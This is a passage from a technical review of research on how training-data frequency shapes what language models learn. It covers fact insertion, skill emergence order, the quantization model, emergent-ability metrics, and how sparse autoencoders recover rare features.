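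How much the 1B model remembered also depended on when the copies appeared. When they all came in the first quarter of training, the model had forgotten them by the end. It remembered more when they all came in the last quarter than when they were spread over the whole run. These results are more direct evidence of forgetting in language models than the gradient measurements are.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) asked how often a model needs to see a fact to learn it. Every 1,000 steps, their algorithm measured how well a model with 1.5 billion parameters knew a set of invented facts, then raised or lowered the facts' frequency to keep the model's knowledge on a planned course. The model ended close to the target and answered 25 percent of questions about the facts correctly. Smaller models trained with the same insertions did worse. Synthetic mathematics problems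 made up 0.09 percent of the data, and models learned to solve them only if they had at least 546 million parameters.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) continued training existing models on sentences that linked fictional people to institutions at different relative frequencies. In all nine runs, the models came to prefer the more frequent link, but the average effect was about ten times as large in Ministral as in Llama.

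A fact that is too rare for a model to recall can still slightly improve its loss. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compared documents that OLMo 2 was trained on exactly once with matched documents it was never trained on. One exposure improved the loss by an average of 0.022 nats per token, and the effect went in the expected direction in 85 percent of pairs. The point at which a fact appears to be learned therefore depends on the measure, since loss can improve long before a model can produce the fact.

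### What counts as the same skill

In these experiments, the researchers define in advance what to count. For natural skills, it is less clear which examples should be counted together. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, inserted 2,048 invented facts into bilingual training data, up to 1,000 times in each language. Accuracy rose with the number of exposures, but almost only in the language of those exposures, so each fact practically had a separate frequency in each language. In an English–Arabic model with 360 million parameters, seeing a fact in one language was worth 0.9 percent as much for answering in the other as seeing it there directly. At 7 billion parameters, a similar comparison gave 5.9 percent. No knowledge transferred even between two copies of English if the model used separate tokens for each.

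Repeating examples is also different from practising a skill. Wei and colleagues found that models memorised the inserted test questions but mostly got no better at other questions from the same tests. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) reports a similar result in models trained to find web pages. After 16 exposures to each query-page pair, a 0.6-billion-parameter model ranked the right page first more often than a 14-billion-parameter model did after two exposures. But the repetition didn't help with new queries. The invented tasks in OLMo had thousands of different examples, which may be why larger models could learn the rule. If a natural skill had the same total frequency but fewer distinct examples, models might only ever memorise the answers.

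Like the parity and regression tasks, the invented tasks are unusually isolated. Their tokens have arbitrary meanings and their answers are unrelated to the surrounding text, so a model can reuse little of what it has learned from ordinary language. Huang and colleagues varied only frequency in OLMo because the complexity of natural tasks is hard to define. They chose frequencies similar to those of tasks that OLMo normally learns, and did not test larger models or much longer training. They say their account complements explanations based on what a network can represent or how efficiently it uses data.

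*Rewriting History* (2025) tests more natural knowledge by adding or removing training documents relevant to particular facts. Adding documents generally helped models learn a fact, and removing them generally hindered learning. But models failed to learn some facts despite the additions and learned others despite the removals, perhaps because a search for relevant documents misses some of the text that teaches a fact.

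## Observation: checkpoints, single tokens and facts

Insertion experiments show how frequency affects tasks and facts that researchers invented. To find out whether models also learn from ordinary text in order of frequency, researchers have to examine models that other people trained for other purposes. Nobody varied frequency on its own in those models, so anything that tends to accompany it, such as simplicity, could be the real cause. It is also unclear how to measure the frequency of most skills. The frequency of facts is easier to measure, because a program can search the training text for documents that mention the things a fact connects.

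### Facts and their supporting documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, compared models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of training documents that supported the answers. For a question about the city of Dante's birth, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The study therefore measured frequency, but only roughly. When the researchers read one randomly chosen document for each of 300 questions, 33 percent contained enough information to answer the question and another 27 percent contained something relevant.

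Accuracy still rose clearly with the number of supporting documents. BLOOM-176B, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when they had around 10 such documents, and more than 55 percent when they had around 10,000. Accuracy depended on how often the fact appeared, not on how well known its subject was. Among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mentioned only one of them didn't predict accuracy.

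Rare questions might also be harder for reasons unrelated to frequency. Kandpal and colleagues checked this with human annotators, who did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so the rare questions were probably not confusing or badly worded. But the annotators had the relevant text in front of them, so their scores don't show that rare facts are as easy to store as common ones.

Kandpal and colleagues got better evidence from a retraining experiment. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, then trained it again from scratch without any of the documents that supported a sample of questions, which removed about 30 percent of the text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many supporting documents but barely changed on those that had few, which the first model mostly got wrong anyway. The second model also trained for 30 percent fewer steps, but that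 made it only slightly worse overall. The supporting documents therefore seem to cause the recall. Because the experiment compares all of a fact's documents with none of them, it doesn't show how much each additional document helps.

BLOOM's trivia accuracy rises gradually as the count grows a thousandfold, whereas Gu and colleagues found a sharp threshold for inserted biographies. The two results are compatible because trivia facts differ in how clearly documents state them and how easy they are to guess. Each fact could have a sharp threshold at a different count, and average accuracy would still rise gradually.

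Larger models recall more facts at a given number of supporting documents. On questions with more than 100,000 supporting documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the 560-million-parameter version, so the small model lacked many very common facts. On questions with fewer than 100, accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated this trend and estimated that competitive accuracy on rare questions would take about 10^15 parameters, more than 5,000 times the size of BLOOM-176B.

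That forecast assumes that only model size grows, because all the BLOOM models learned from the same collection of text. Newer models have also trained on much more text. Kandpal and colleagues didn't expect this to help much, since a fivefold increase in data usually brings small gains and the same facts tend to be rare in different collections. Across five large text collections, the rank correlations between document counts ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) conclude that scaling has improved average performance but that failures on low-frequency knowledge persist. This suggests that newer models still depend on frequency, but it is a qualitative judgement. Measuring how far the curve has moved would require repeating the document counts for recent models with open training data.

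### A shared order of emergence

Skills are harder to count than facts, because a text can use a skill, such as forming plurals, without naming it. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked instead whether different models acquire skills in the same order. They call the idea that models do so the implicit curriculum hypothesis. They did not measure how often the training text uses each skill, so any connection with frequency is an inference.

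The researchers wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "child" into "children", and 38 composite ones, such as turning "child" into "CHILDREN". They ran all 91 on checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The models came from the OLMo-2, OLMo-3, Pythia and LLM360 families and had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. A task's emergence point was the first checkpoint at which accuracy passed a fixed threshold, 80 percent in the main comparison.

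Copying text and working out simple pronouns came early. Changing letters to upper or lower case came next, then plurals and verb forms, then translation. Multi-step arithmetic, harder reasoning and many of the composites came last or not at all. The average rank correlation between two models' orders was 0.81, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Even the least similar pair reached 0.64. (Liu, Sun and colleagues describe nine models, but the 45 pairs in this comparison come from ten, including a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia.)

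Some of this agreement probably comes from tasks that the models never learned. These tasks tie for last place in each model's ranking, so failing at the same tasks raises the correlation between models, regardless of the order in which they learn the others.

The agreement also depends on using a fixed threshold. With a relative threshold, a task counts as emerged once the model reaches a set fraction of its own best accuracy on that task. The average correlation fell to 0.53 when that fraction was one half and 0.50 when it was 80 percent, and it was below 0.1 for some pairs of models. Liu, Sun and colleagues suggest that relative thresholds count tasks as emerged when the model hasn't learned them. For example, a model whose best accuracy is 10 percent would pass the one-half threshold at 5 percent. That is a good reason to prefer fixed thresholds, but relative ones also break up the tie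 for last place, which could account for some of the drop.

We would expect models trained on similar text to learn tasks in a similar order whether that order depended on frequency or on how hard each task is for a transformer, so the shared order is not evidence for one explanation over the other. Comparing models with different training data might help. Amber trained mainly on natural language and Crystal on a mixture with much more code, yet their orders had a correlation of 0.87. This would be evidence against frequency if the tasks were much more common in one mixture than in the other, but nobody counted how often they appeared. Kandpal and colleagues' document counts suggest that, at least for facts, frequency rankings can be very similar even in collections that different people assembled.

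The results on composite tasks are similarly ambiguous. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite emerged no earlier than its parts, as it should if models build composite skills from simpler ones. But any text that requires the composite skill also requires its parts, so the parts are at least as frequent and should also come first if models learn skills in order of frequency. In 19 cases, the composite emerged before one of its parts, and in three cases before both. All three involved picking out a first letter. The simple version of that task can use a whole phrase, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composites use single words, so the simple version may have been harder.

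Liu, Sun and colleagues also predicted learning curves from a model's internal activity. For each task, they averaged the activity in one layer, or in a few attention heads, over prompts that the model answered correctly. They then left out one composite task at a time and estimated its learning curve from the curves of tasks with similar averages. Depending on the model, the predictions accounted for 68 to 84 percent of the variation in accuracy over training. Tasks that a model handles in similar ways therefore tend to develop on similar schedules. Unlike an estimate of frequency, which might forecast an ability before it appears, this method needs a model that can already do the task.

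### Loss on single tokens

Michaud and colleagues looked for quanta in Pythia without choosing any tasks beforehand. They recorded the loss on each of about 10 million tokens for models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the layers that convert tokens to and from vectors.

In the parity experiment, losses fell into two groups, one for solved subtasks and one for unsolved ones, but Pythia's losses did not split this way. Losses near zero were the most common, and larger models had them on more tokens, but most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of around 5 to 10 bits. A loss of 5 bits means the model gave the right token a probability of 1 in 32, and 10 bits means 1 in 1,024.

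On some tokens, the loss dropped abruptly at one model size, but more typically it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues call the first kind of token *monogenic*, because it depends on one quantum, as some inherited diseases depend on one gene. They call the second kind *polygenic*, because it depends on many quanta that each improve the prediction a little. They had only one training run for each size, so some of the abrupt drops may be due to chance differences between runs.

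These curves don't show how often the model uses each skill. To estimate this, Michaud and colleagues tried to group tokens by the skill that the model used to predict them. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats, leaving out many that it could have copied from earlier in the text. They calculated the gradient of the loss for each token, because predictions that use the same part of the network should have gradients that point in similar directions. They then used a clustering algorithm to group tokens with similar gradients, and used the size of each group to estimate how often the model uses the corresponding skill.

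Many groups made sense. One contained the next number in various numerical sequences, so the model seemed to be using a single rule to predict different tokens. But most groups consisted of a single token in similar contexts.

The theory predicts that group size should fall with rank as a power law. Pythia's parameter exponent of 0.083 implies a slope of about −1.08 on logarithmic axes. Michaud and colleagues measured a slope of about −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000, and put the uncertainty of their method at 0.2 or more. The result is consistent with the prediction, but also with very different ones. A slope of −1.24 would mean a parameter exponent α of 0.24, and an error of 0.2 either way allows anything from 0.04 to 0.44. Halving the excess loss would take about five times as many parameters if α were 0.44, and more than 30 million times as many if it were 0.04.

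A control experiment suggests that the method is also biased. When Michaud and colleagues applied it to a network trained on parity subtasks whose frequencies had a known slope of −1.4, it gave about −1.1. If the same bias affected Pythia, the true slope would be steeper than −1.24 and further from the prediction. Word frequencies could also produce a slope near −1 even without quanta, since most groups contain a single token and token frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law. The analysis used only one fully trained model, so it could not show whether the skills in large groups were learned first.

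The training curves fit the theory less well. For an α of 0.083, the loss should fall as a power law in the number of training steps, with an exponent of about 0.077. In the Pythia models that Michaud and colleagues measured, the exponent was between 0.037 and 0.06.

### When sudden progress comes from the metric

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the way researchers score a test can make a large model's abilities seem to appear suddenly. Such abilities had seemed to be examples of the skills that the quantization model assumes, which a network either has or lacks.

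Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly as a power law in the number of parameters N. The probability q of getting one token right then rises smoothly as well:

q = e^(−(c/N)^β)

where c and β are positive constants. If an answer has K tokens, the test gives credit only when all of them are right, and errors are independent, accuracy is about q^K. For a five-token answer, equal improvements in q have very unequal effects on the score.

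| Chance that each token is right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 3.1% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while accuracy stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test set exaggerates the effect, because with 100 questions a model in the first row would score exactly zero about four times out of five.

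Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models of four sizes, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Accuracy rose suddenly with size when answers were four or five digits long. When the researchers scored the same outputs by how many tokens needed correcting, progress was gradual. On a larger test set, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. More than 92 percent of the abilities that an earlier analysis had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench appeared under two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the correct option is the model's top choice.

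Scoring of this kind can also affect the order in which tasks emerge. The implicit curriculum study required answers to match exactly, and the answers varied in length. To pass its 80 percent threshold, a model needs to get 80 percent of tokens right if answers are one token long, but nearly 96 percent if they are five tokens long and errors are independent. A task with long answers could therefore emerge later than one with short answers even if the model had learned both equally well.

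Some sudden changes remain under smoother metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that performance on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, began to improve only once a model's pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. This held even when the researchers measured the probability of the correct choice instead of accuracy. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that the thresholds Gu and colleagues found for biographies also appear in the validation loss, which is continuous. It also cites work by Zhao and colleagues in which runs with different random seeds fell into two groups, even under smoother metrics. Two groups with little in between are hard to explain if every run improves gradually, and Michaud and colleagues lacked this kind of evidence for Pythia. *Evidence of Phase Transitions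 in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found abrupt changes in several continuous measures at the same time.

The argument about metrics therefore explains many apparent jumps but not all of them. It also doesn't refute the quantization model. That model predicts that progress on a test looks sudden if the test depends on one quantum, or on several of similar rank, and averages out to a smooth curve if its quanta are spread over many ranks, which is how Michaud and colleagues explain the gradual curves for most tokens.

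Almost any smooth curve can be written as the sum of enough small jumps, which is a problem for this reply. They concede that a smooth account might be simpler, which reflects this problem. Polygenic tokens would support the theory, rather than protect it from contrary evidence, only if someone found the separate jumps inside a smooth curve.

The frequency hypothesis doesn't require discrete skills. Even if every skill improved gradually, common ones could still reach a given accuracy first. But when a skill emerged would then depend on an arbitrary accuracy threshold, and changing that threshold could reverse the order of two skills whose learning curves cross. The claim would be clearest for pairs in which the more common skill stays ahead throughout training.

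### Breakthroughs inside a smooth curve

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such jumps. They needed very frequent checkpoints, so they trained two small models, with 9 million and 40 million parameters, instead of using released ones.

Their method tracks the loss on each example separately and divides each change in that loss among several directions in parameter space. It uses the directions in which the average loss curves most sharply. For each direction, an algorithm then groups the examples whose loss changed at similar times because of movement along that direction. An example that needs two skills can therefore belong to different groups for different directions.

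The smaller model learned to add three-digit numbers, a task whose component skills are easy to label. Grouping examples by their total loss separated the digit positions but not the examples that required carrying a 1. Only 51 percent of the examples in the best group involved a carry, compared with 97 percent when the loss was split by direction. About 36 percent of the groups from the split loss also showed a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off, but none of the groups from the total loss did.

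In the larger model, which was trained on Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 directions that lowered the loss on average had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group, for example, consisted of places where the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Some groups moved in opposite directions, which resembles gradient interference. As the model improved on noun phrases that rename the noun before them, it got worse on similar-looking phrases such as items in a list, though usually by less than it had gained.

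The addition result is more convincing than the Wikipedia one, because the researchers knew in advance that carrying was a separate skill, whereas in the Wikipedia model they found the groups first and described them afterwards. Dividing the loss along many directions also gives more chances of finding a curve that looks sudden. Kangaslahti and colleagues call the best choice of directions an open question, since a single direction may mix several concepts. They did not compare the timing of the breakthroughs with how often each construction occurs, so their results support separate learning events but don't show whether the model learned common constructions first.

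## Sparse autoencoders: how rare a feature can be and still be found

Tests and losses measure what a model can do, but they don't identify the internal features behind it. To find those, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rebuilds the model's activations from a few active units, called latents, in a large dictionary. Larger dictionaries contain latents for rarer concepts, but this pattern may come partly from the SAE, which also learns by minimising an average loss. It is therefore not direct evidence that the model learned its features in order of frequency.

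### A second network with an average loss

For every token that a language model reads, one of its hidden layers holds a list of numbers, x. The SAE computes the activity fᵢ of each latent and then a reconstruction x̂:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + cᵢ)

x̂ = d₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here eᵢ is the direction along which latent i reads the activations, cᵢ sets how strong the signal must be before the latent responds, and dᵢ is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. The constant d₀ is the same for every input. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to a commercial language model, training minimises the average over all inputs of

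|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + f₃|d₃| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, which keeps most latents at zero on any one token. A common alternative, the TopK SAE, has no such penalty and keeps only the k most active latents. In both cases, researchers hope each dᵢ will match one of the overlapping directions the model uses for its features.

Suppose a feature is present on a fraction p of inputs, always at strength 1, and its direction is perpendicular to all others. Without a latent for it, the squared error on those inputs is 1. With one, the error is zero and the sparsity penalty is λ, so the latent lowers the average loss by p(1 − λ). Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, use this argument to show that an SAE with N latents does best by giving one to each of the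 N most common features. The argument is the same as the one for quanta, with latents in place of skills.

A feature can therefore be missing from an SAE because it was too rare for the model to represent, or because the model represents it but it was too rare for the SAE to learn a latent for it. Frequency is not the only factor, since the model is trained to make good predictions while the SAE is trained to reconstruct the model's activations. Squared error grows with the square of a feature's strength, so a latent for a faint feature reduces the SAE's error only slightly, even if the model depends on that feature.

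### Chemical elements and London boroughs

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in March 2024. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. Many latents in the larger SAEs were dead, here meaning that they were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens.

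To test whether a dictionary covered a concept, the researchers gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents that were most active on the last token. A language model described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60 percent of the boroughs. A missing latent therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. The activations may also represent a concept through a combination of broader latents. Templeton and colleagues point out that one latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state would together specify New York City.

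Whether a concept had a latent depended closely on how often the training text mentioned it. Nearly every frequently mentioned chemical element had one, while rarely mentioned elements did not. The researchers repeated the count for cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. The frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent was similar across categories, and always slightly below one divided by the number of live latents.

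| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Live latents | Even chance of a latent at slightly below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | about 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

By this rule, an SAE needs about a billion live latents to find a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. If it also needs a fixed number of examples of each concept, the training data would have to grow in proportion.

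We would expect this rule if SAEs added concepts in order of frequency and the k-th most common concept had a frequency proportional to 1/k. The order was not strict, because a concept's chance of having a latent rose gradually with its frequency instead of jumping from zero to one. The counting method probably explains some of this gradual rise. The researchers searched the text for each name as a separate word, so their count for the element lead includes the verb.

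This is strong evidence about SAEs but ambiguous evidence about the model, because the two were trained on very similar data, so a concept that was rare for one was rare for the other. Templeton and colleagues say it is unclear how much a concept's frequency in each dataset mattered. The borough test suggests that the SAE's own selection matters a lot, at least for concepts near the threshold.

### Does a larger dictionary just continue the list?

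In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove a version of the frequency order with weaker assumptions. They assume that a model builds its activations from a fixed set of features, only a few of which are active at once, and that the SAE gets within a constant factor of the lowest possible loss. An SAE with m latents then recovers every feature whose frequency is sufficiently far above the combined frequency of all features after the m-th. If frequencies are proportional to the inverse square of rank, the guarantee covers only a number of features proportional to the square root of m, though SAEs recovered far more in simulations.

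The theory predicts that larger SAEs will also find most of the features that a small one finds. Peng and colleagues tested this using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70 percent of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAE had a close match in every larger SAE, and latents for more common features were more likely to persist. The larger SAEs had about as many broad latents as the smaller ones, plus a longer tail of specific ones.

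They also trained SAEs of equal size on different collections of text, using the same embedding models. Between 26 and 59 percent of the directions matched across collections, far more than chance would produce, and features that were common in both collections were the most likely to match. The rest did not match, even though the model was identical. The features an SAE finds therefore depend on the text that researchers run through the model as well as on what the model has learned.

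### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary can also divide up a concept that a smaller one already covered, which researchers call feature splitting. The smallest SAE of Claude 3 Sonnet had one latent for San Francisco. The middle one had two and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. The two larger SAEs also had nearby latents related to earthquakes, which had no counterpart in the smallest. Splitting still produces latents for rarer things, since a part is never more common than the whole, but it uses latents that could have covered concepts that had none.

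Splitting usually does little harm to interpretation. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with an uppercase "L", which together clearly cover the letter. Absorption is harder to notice. It happens when a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs where the general one should activate.

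Their main example comes from an SAE of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model. One latent responded to most words that begin with S, but not to "short". The model could spell the word, and a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) detected the initial S. A separate latent for "short" was active instead, and its direction included a small component of the S direction. When the researchers removed that component, switching off the "short" latent no longer had a significant effect on whether the model named the right letter, so this latent had also been supplying the information that the word starts with S.

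The penalty on activity explains why. Suppose the directions for "short" and for an initial S are perpendicular, and each is present at strength 1. If two separate latents are active on "short", the penalty is 2λ. A single latent that points along the sum of the two directions gives the same reconstruction with an activation of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. Training favours the smaller penalty, so the S latent learns not to respond to "short".

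Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features, one active on 25 percent of inputs and the others on 5 percent each. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When one of the rare features occurred only together with the common one, the latent for the common feature stopped responding to inputs that contained both, so it was active on 20 percent of inputs although the feature was present on 25 percent. Absorption can thus distort the frequencies that researchers would use to test whether features are learned in order of frequency.

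Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they examined. It was more common in wider dictionaries and in those that allowed fewer active latents. A larger dictionary may therefore cover more of the rare concepts while its latents for common ones become less complete.

Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. In an SAE with 512 latents, a general latent for an initial "a" responded to 96 percent of inputs beginning with "ab". In an SAE with 2,048 latents, the general latent responded to only 24 percent, because a separate latent for "ab" responded instead. But in the largest SAEs, a general latent for "a" reappeared, as Peng and colleagues had predicted. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest, which suggests that too strict a limit on active latents had caused it. Chanin and colleagues doubt that adjusting size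 or sparsity is enough. The two groups studied different models and measured different things, so their results don't settle whether the problem goes away at scale.

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, found that existing SAEs did not faithfully capture concepts arranged in a hierarchy. They proposed a design that picks one latent at a time, subtracts its contribution from the activations and looks for the next latent in what is left. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, tested this design on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features with unequal frequencies. It reconstructed the activations well, partly by using the overlap between directions, but did not learn the true features.

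Matryoshka SAEs produced the best latents in that comparison, though no design recovered the known features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs are trained to reconstruct the activations from the first part of the dictionary alone as well as from the whole. This pushes common, general concepts into the first part, so the design deliberately builds in a frequency order.

### Tiling

The argument that each feature needs one latent fails for features with several dimensions. For example, earlier research found that language models represent days of the week in more than one dimension. We can picture the days as points around a circle, a kind of shape mathematicians call a manifold.

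Michaud, Gorton and McGrath trained SAEs with different numbers of latents to reconstruct points on a circle. SAEs with only a few latents reconstructed the circle well, but they needed several latents active at once. With more latents, each one could cover a short arc and stay inactive elsewhere, which researchers call tiling. This lowered the loss a little further.

each latent covers one small tile of the shape.

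An SAE can therefore keep lowering its loss by spending latents on a common feature that it already reconstructs well. Whether it should do so depends on two rates. Suppose the k-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)), and that n latents reduce the loss on any one feature in proportion to n^(−β). The best allocation makes the last latent on every feature equally valuable, which gives feature k a number of latents proportional to

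k^(−(1+α)/(1+β))

If β is larger than α, tiling soon stops paying. The number of features with at least one latent then grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary. If β is smaller than α, the most common features keep a fixed share of all latents however large the dictionary becomes, and the number of features found grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary a thousand times as large would find only about 126 times as many features. In one simulation, a single common feature could take up latents this way while every other feature needed only one latent. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

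Michaud, Gorton and McGrath could not determine whether real SAEs have this problem. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, they measured a β of about 0.05, low enough for tiling to crowd out rare features under most estimates of α. But real features probably vary in strength as well as direction, which fills in the hollow shape. When they added this variation, extra latents stopped helping the SAEs after about two per dimension. They call this probably the strongest argument against real SAEs having the problem.

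Their estimates of α are also uncertain. In two SAEs of Gemma-2-2B, latent frequencies fell with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, from which they infer an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But if frequencies are proportional to k^(−(α+1)), slopes that shallow would make α negative, and tiling would not crowd out rare features. Absorption and splitting also distort these slopes. If tiling were widespread, many latents should point in almost the same direction as a neighbour, but the researchers found few such latents in the Gemma SAEs.

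### Rare latents are less reproducible

If two SAEs differ only in their random starting values, a latent that appears in both is less likely to be an accident of training. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents several times on one layer of Pythia-160M. They paired the latents of different runs to maximise the total cosine similarity between their directions. The similarity averaged about 0.80 but depended strongly on frequency.

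| Active on, per million tokens | Latents | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Latents with similar directions also tended to have similar meanings. A language model rated how similar the descriptions of paired latents were, and the average was 8.3 out of 10 for pairs with the most similar directions and 1.7 for pairs with the least similar.

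All the runs used the same activations from the same model, so the extra variation among rare latents must come from training the SAE. The rare latents may still represent real features. In a test with 80 artificial features and 160 latents, the SAEs matched the true features well (0.95) but one another less well (0.77), because several latents could represent the same feature equally well. SAEs with too few latents agreed less with both the true features and one another.

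Song and colleagues also examined how an SAE divides a small dictionary among features of different frequency. They trained an SAE with only 80 latents on ten groups of 80 features each, with the kth group's frequency proportional to 1/k. The number of latents per group was roughly proportional to the group's frequency raised to the power 1.4. By that formula, the most common group, with 34 percent of the data, got about 38 latents, and the rarest, with 3.4 percent, got one or two. Common features therefore got more than their share of the dictionary, but the SAE followed frequency only loosely, since strict frequency order would have given all 80 latents to the most common group.

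### Dead latents and unexplained error

Rarity may explain some dead latents, but they don't necessarily show that the SAE ran out of features common enough to learn. A latent that responds on average once in 12 million tokens has about a 43 percent chance of not responding at all in a sample of 10 million, so it would look dead even though it works.

Rarity can't be the whole explanation for dead latents. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the same SAE, with the same settings, had almost no dead latents on the language model GPT-2, while 72 percent of its latents were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. The paper traces the difference to a few dimensions with unusually large activations, which can make latents unresponsive before training begins. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, a measure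 of these outliers had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the initial share of dead latents in TopK SAEs.

The number of dead latents also depends on how the autoencoder is trained. A common remedy is to add a second loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct whatever the live ones don't. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical search, adding this loss reduced the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38 out of 9,216. Having many dead latents therefore doesn't mean that the model has no more features to find.

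The part of a model's activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct is more likely to contain missing features. In Claude 3 Sonnet, this error accounted for up to 35 percent of the variance. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath mention two possible causes of the error, which researchers sometimes call dark matter. The activations may contain a huge number of very rare features, or SAEs may be built on wrong assumptions about how models represent information.

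A rough calculation shows how many rare features the first explanation would need. If 300 active latents account for 65 percent of the variance, and the missing features are equally strong, the other 35 percent corresponds to about 160 missing features on every token. If each occurs once in 10 million tokens, there must be about 1.6 billion of them. That is possible, but wrong assumptions probably explain some of the error. Chanin and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues, which found that some of the error cannot be broken down into linear directions.

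A lower reconstruction error doesn't necessarily mean a better SAE. On Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents despite reconstructing the activations poorly. Rare features also contribute so little to the average error that an SAE could miss thousands of them and barely increase it.

### Training SAEs to find rare features

Some researchers have tried to remove the frequency bias from SAE training. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) point out that the average gradient for a latent's direction is proportional to the fraction of inputs on which its feature is active. If the kth most common of 16,384 features had a frequency proportional to 1/k, ordinary gradient descent would take at least 16,384 times as long to correct the slowest direction as the fastest. Even with Adam,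 which is used to train many SAEs, the ratio would be at least 128 under simplifying assumptions.

Their method divides the gradient by a matrix that records how often each latent is active and how often latents are active together. Under idealised conditions, this cancels ρ exactly, so rare and common features are learned at the same rate. They also replaced the usual encoder with a repeated calculation in which overlapping latents compete to explain the input. On artificial data, the method detected the rarest quarter of features better than the other SAEs they tested.

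On Gemma-2-2B, they measured how accurately the best single latent classified texts in 113 tasks. Accuracy rose from 77.1 to 78.9 percent as the dictionary grew from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents, while two standard designs improved by only about 0.6 points. These tasks don't specifically test rare concepts, so the direct evidence on rarity comes from artificial data. The method also needs more computation per example. Still, if a different optimizer finds rarer features in the same model, the usual order of discovery must partly reflect how researchers train SAEs.

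Latents for rare concepts are also hard to evaluate, because there are few examples to check them against. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched latents to labelled attributes in photographs of birds. One rare attribute was purple underparts, and none of the four images retrieved for the match showed it.

### From the SAE's order to the model's

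The three SAEs of Claude 3 Sonnet differed in size but were all applied to the same finished model. The order in which concepts appear as the dictionary grows is therefore the order in which SAEs find them. It doesn't show when the model learned each concept, or which concepts would appear first as models get larger.

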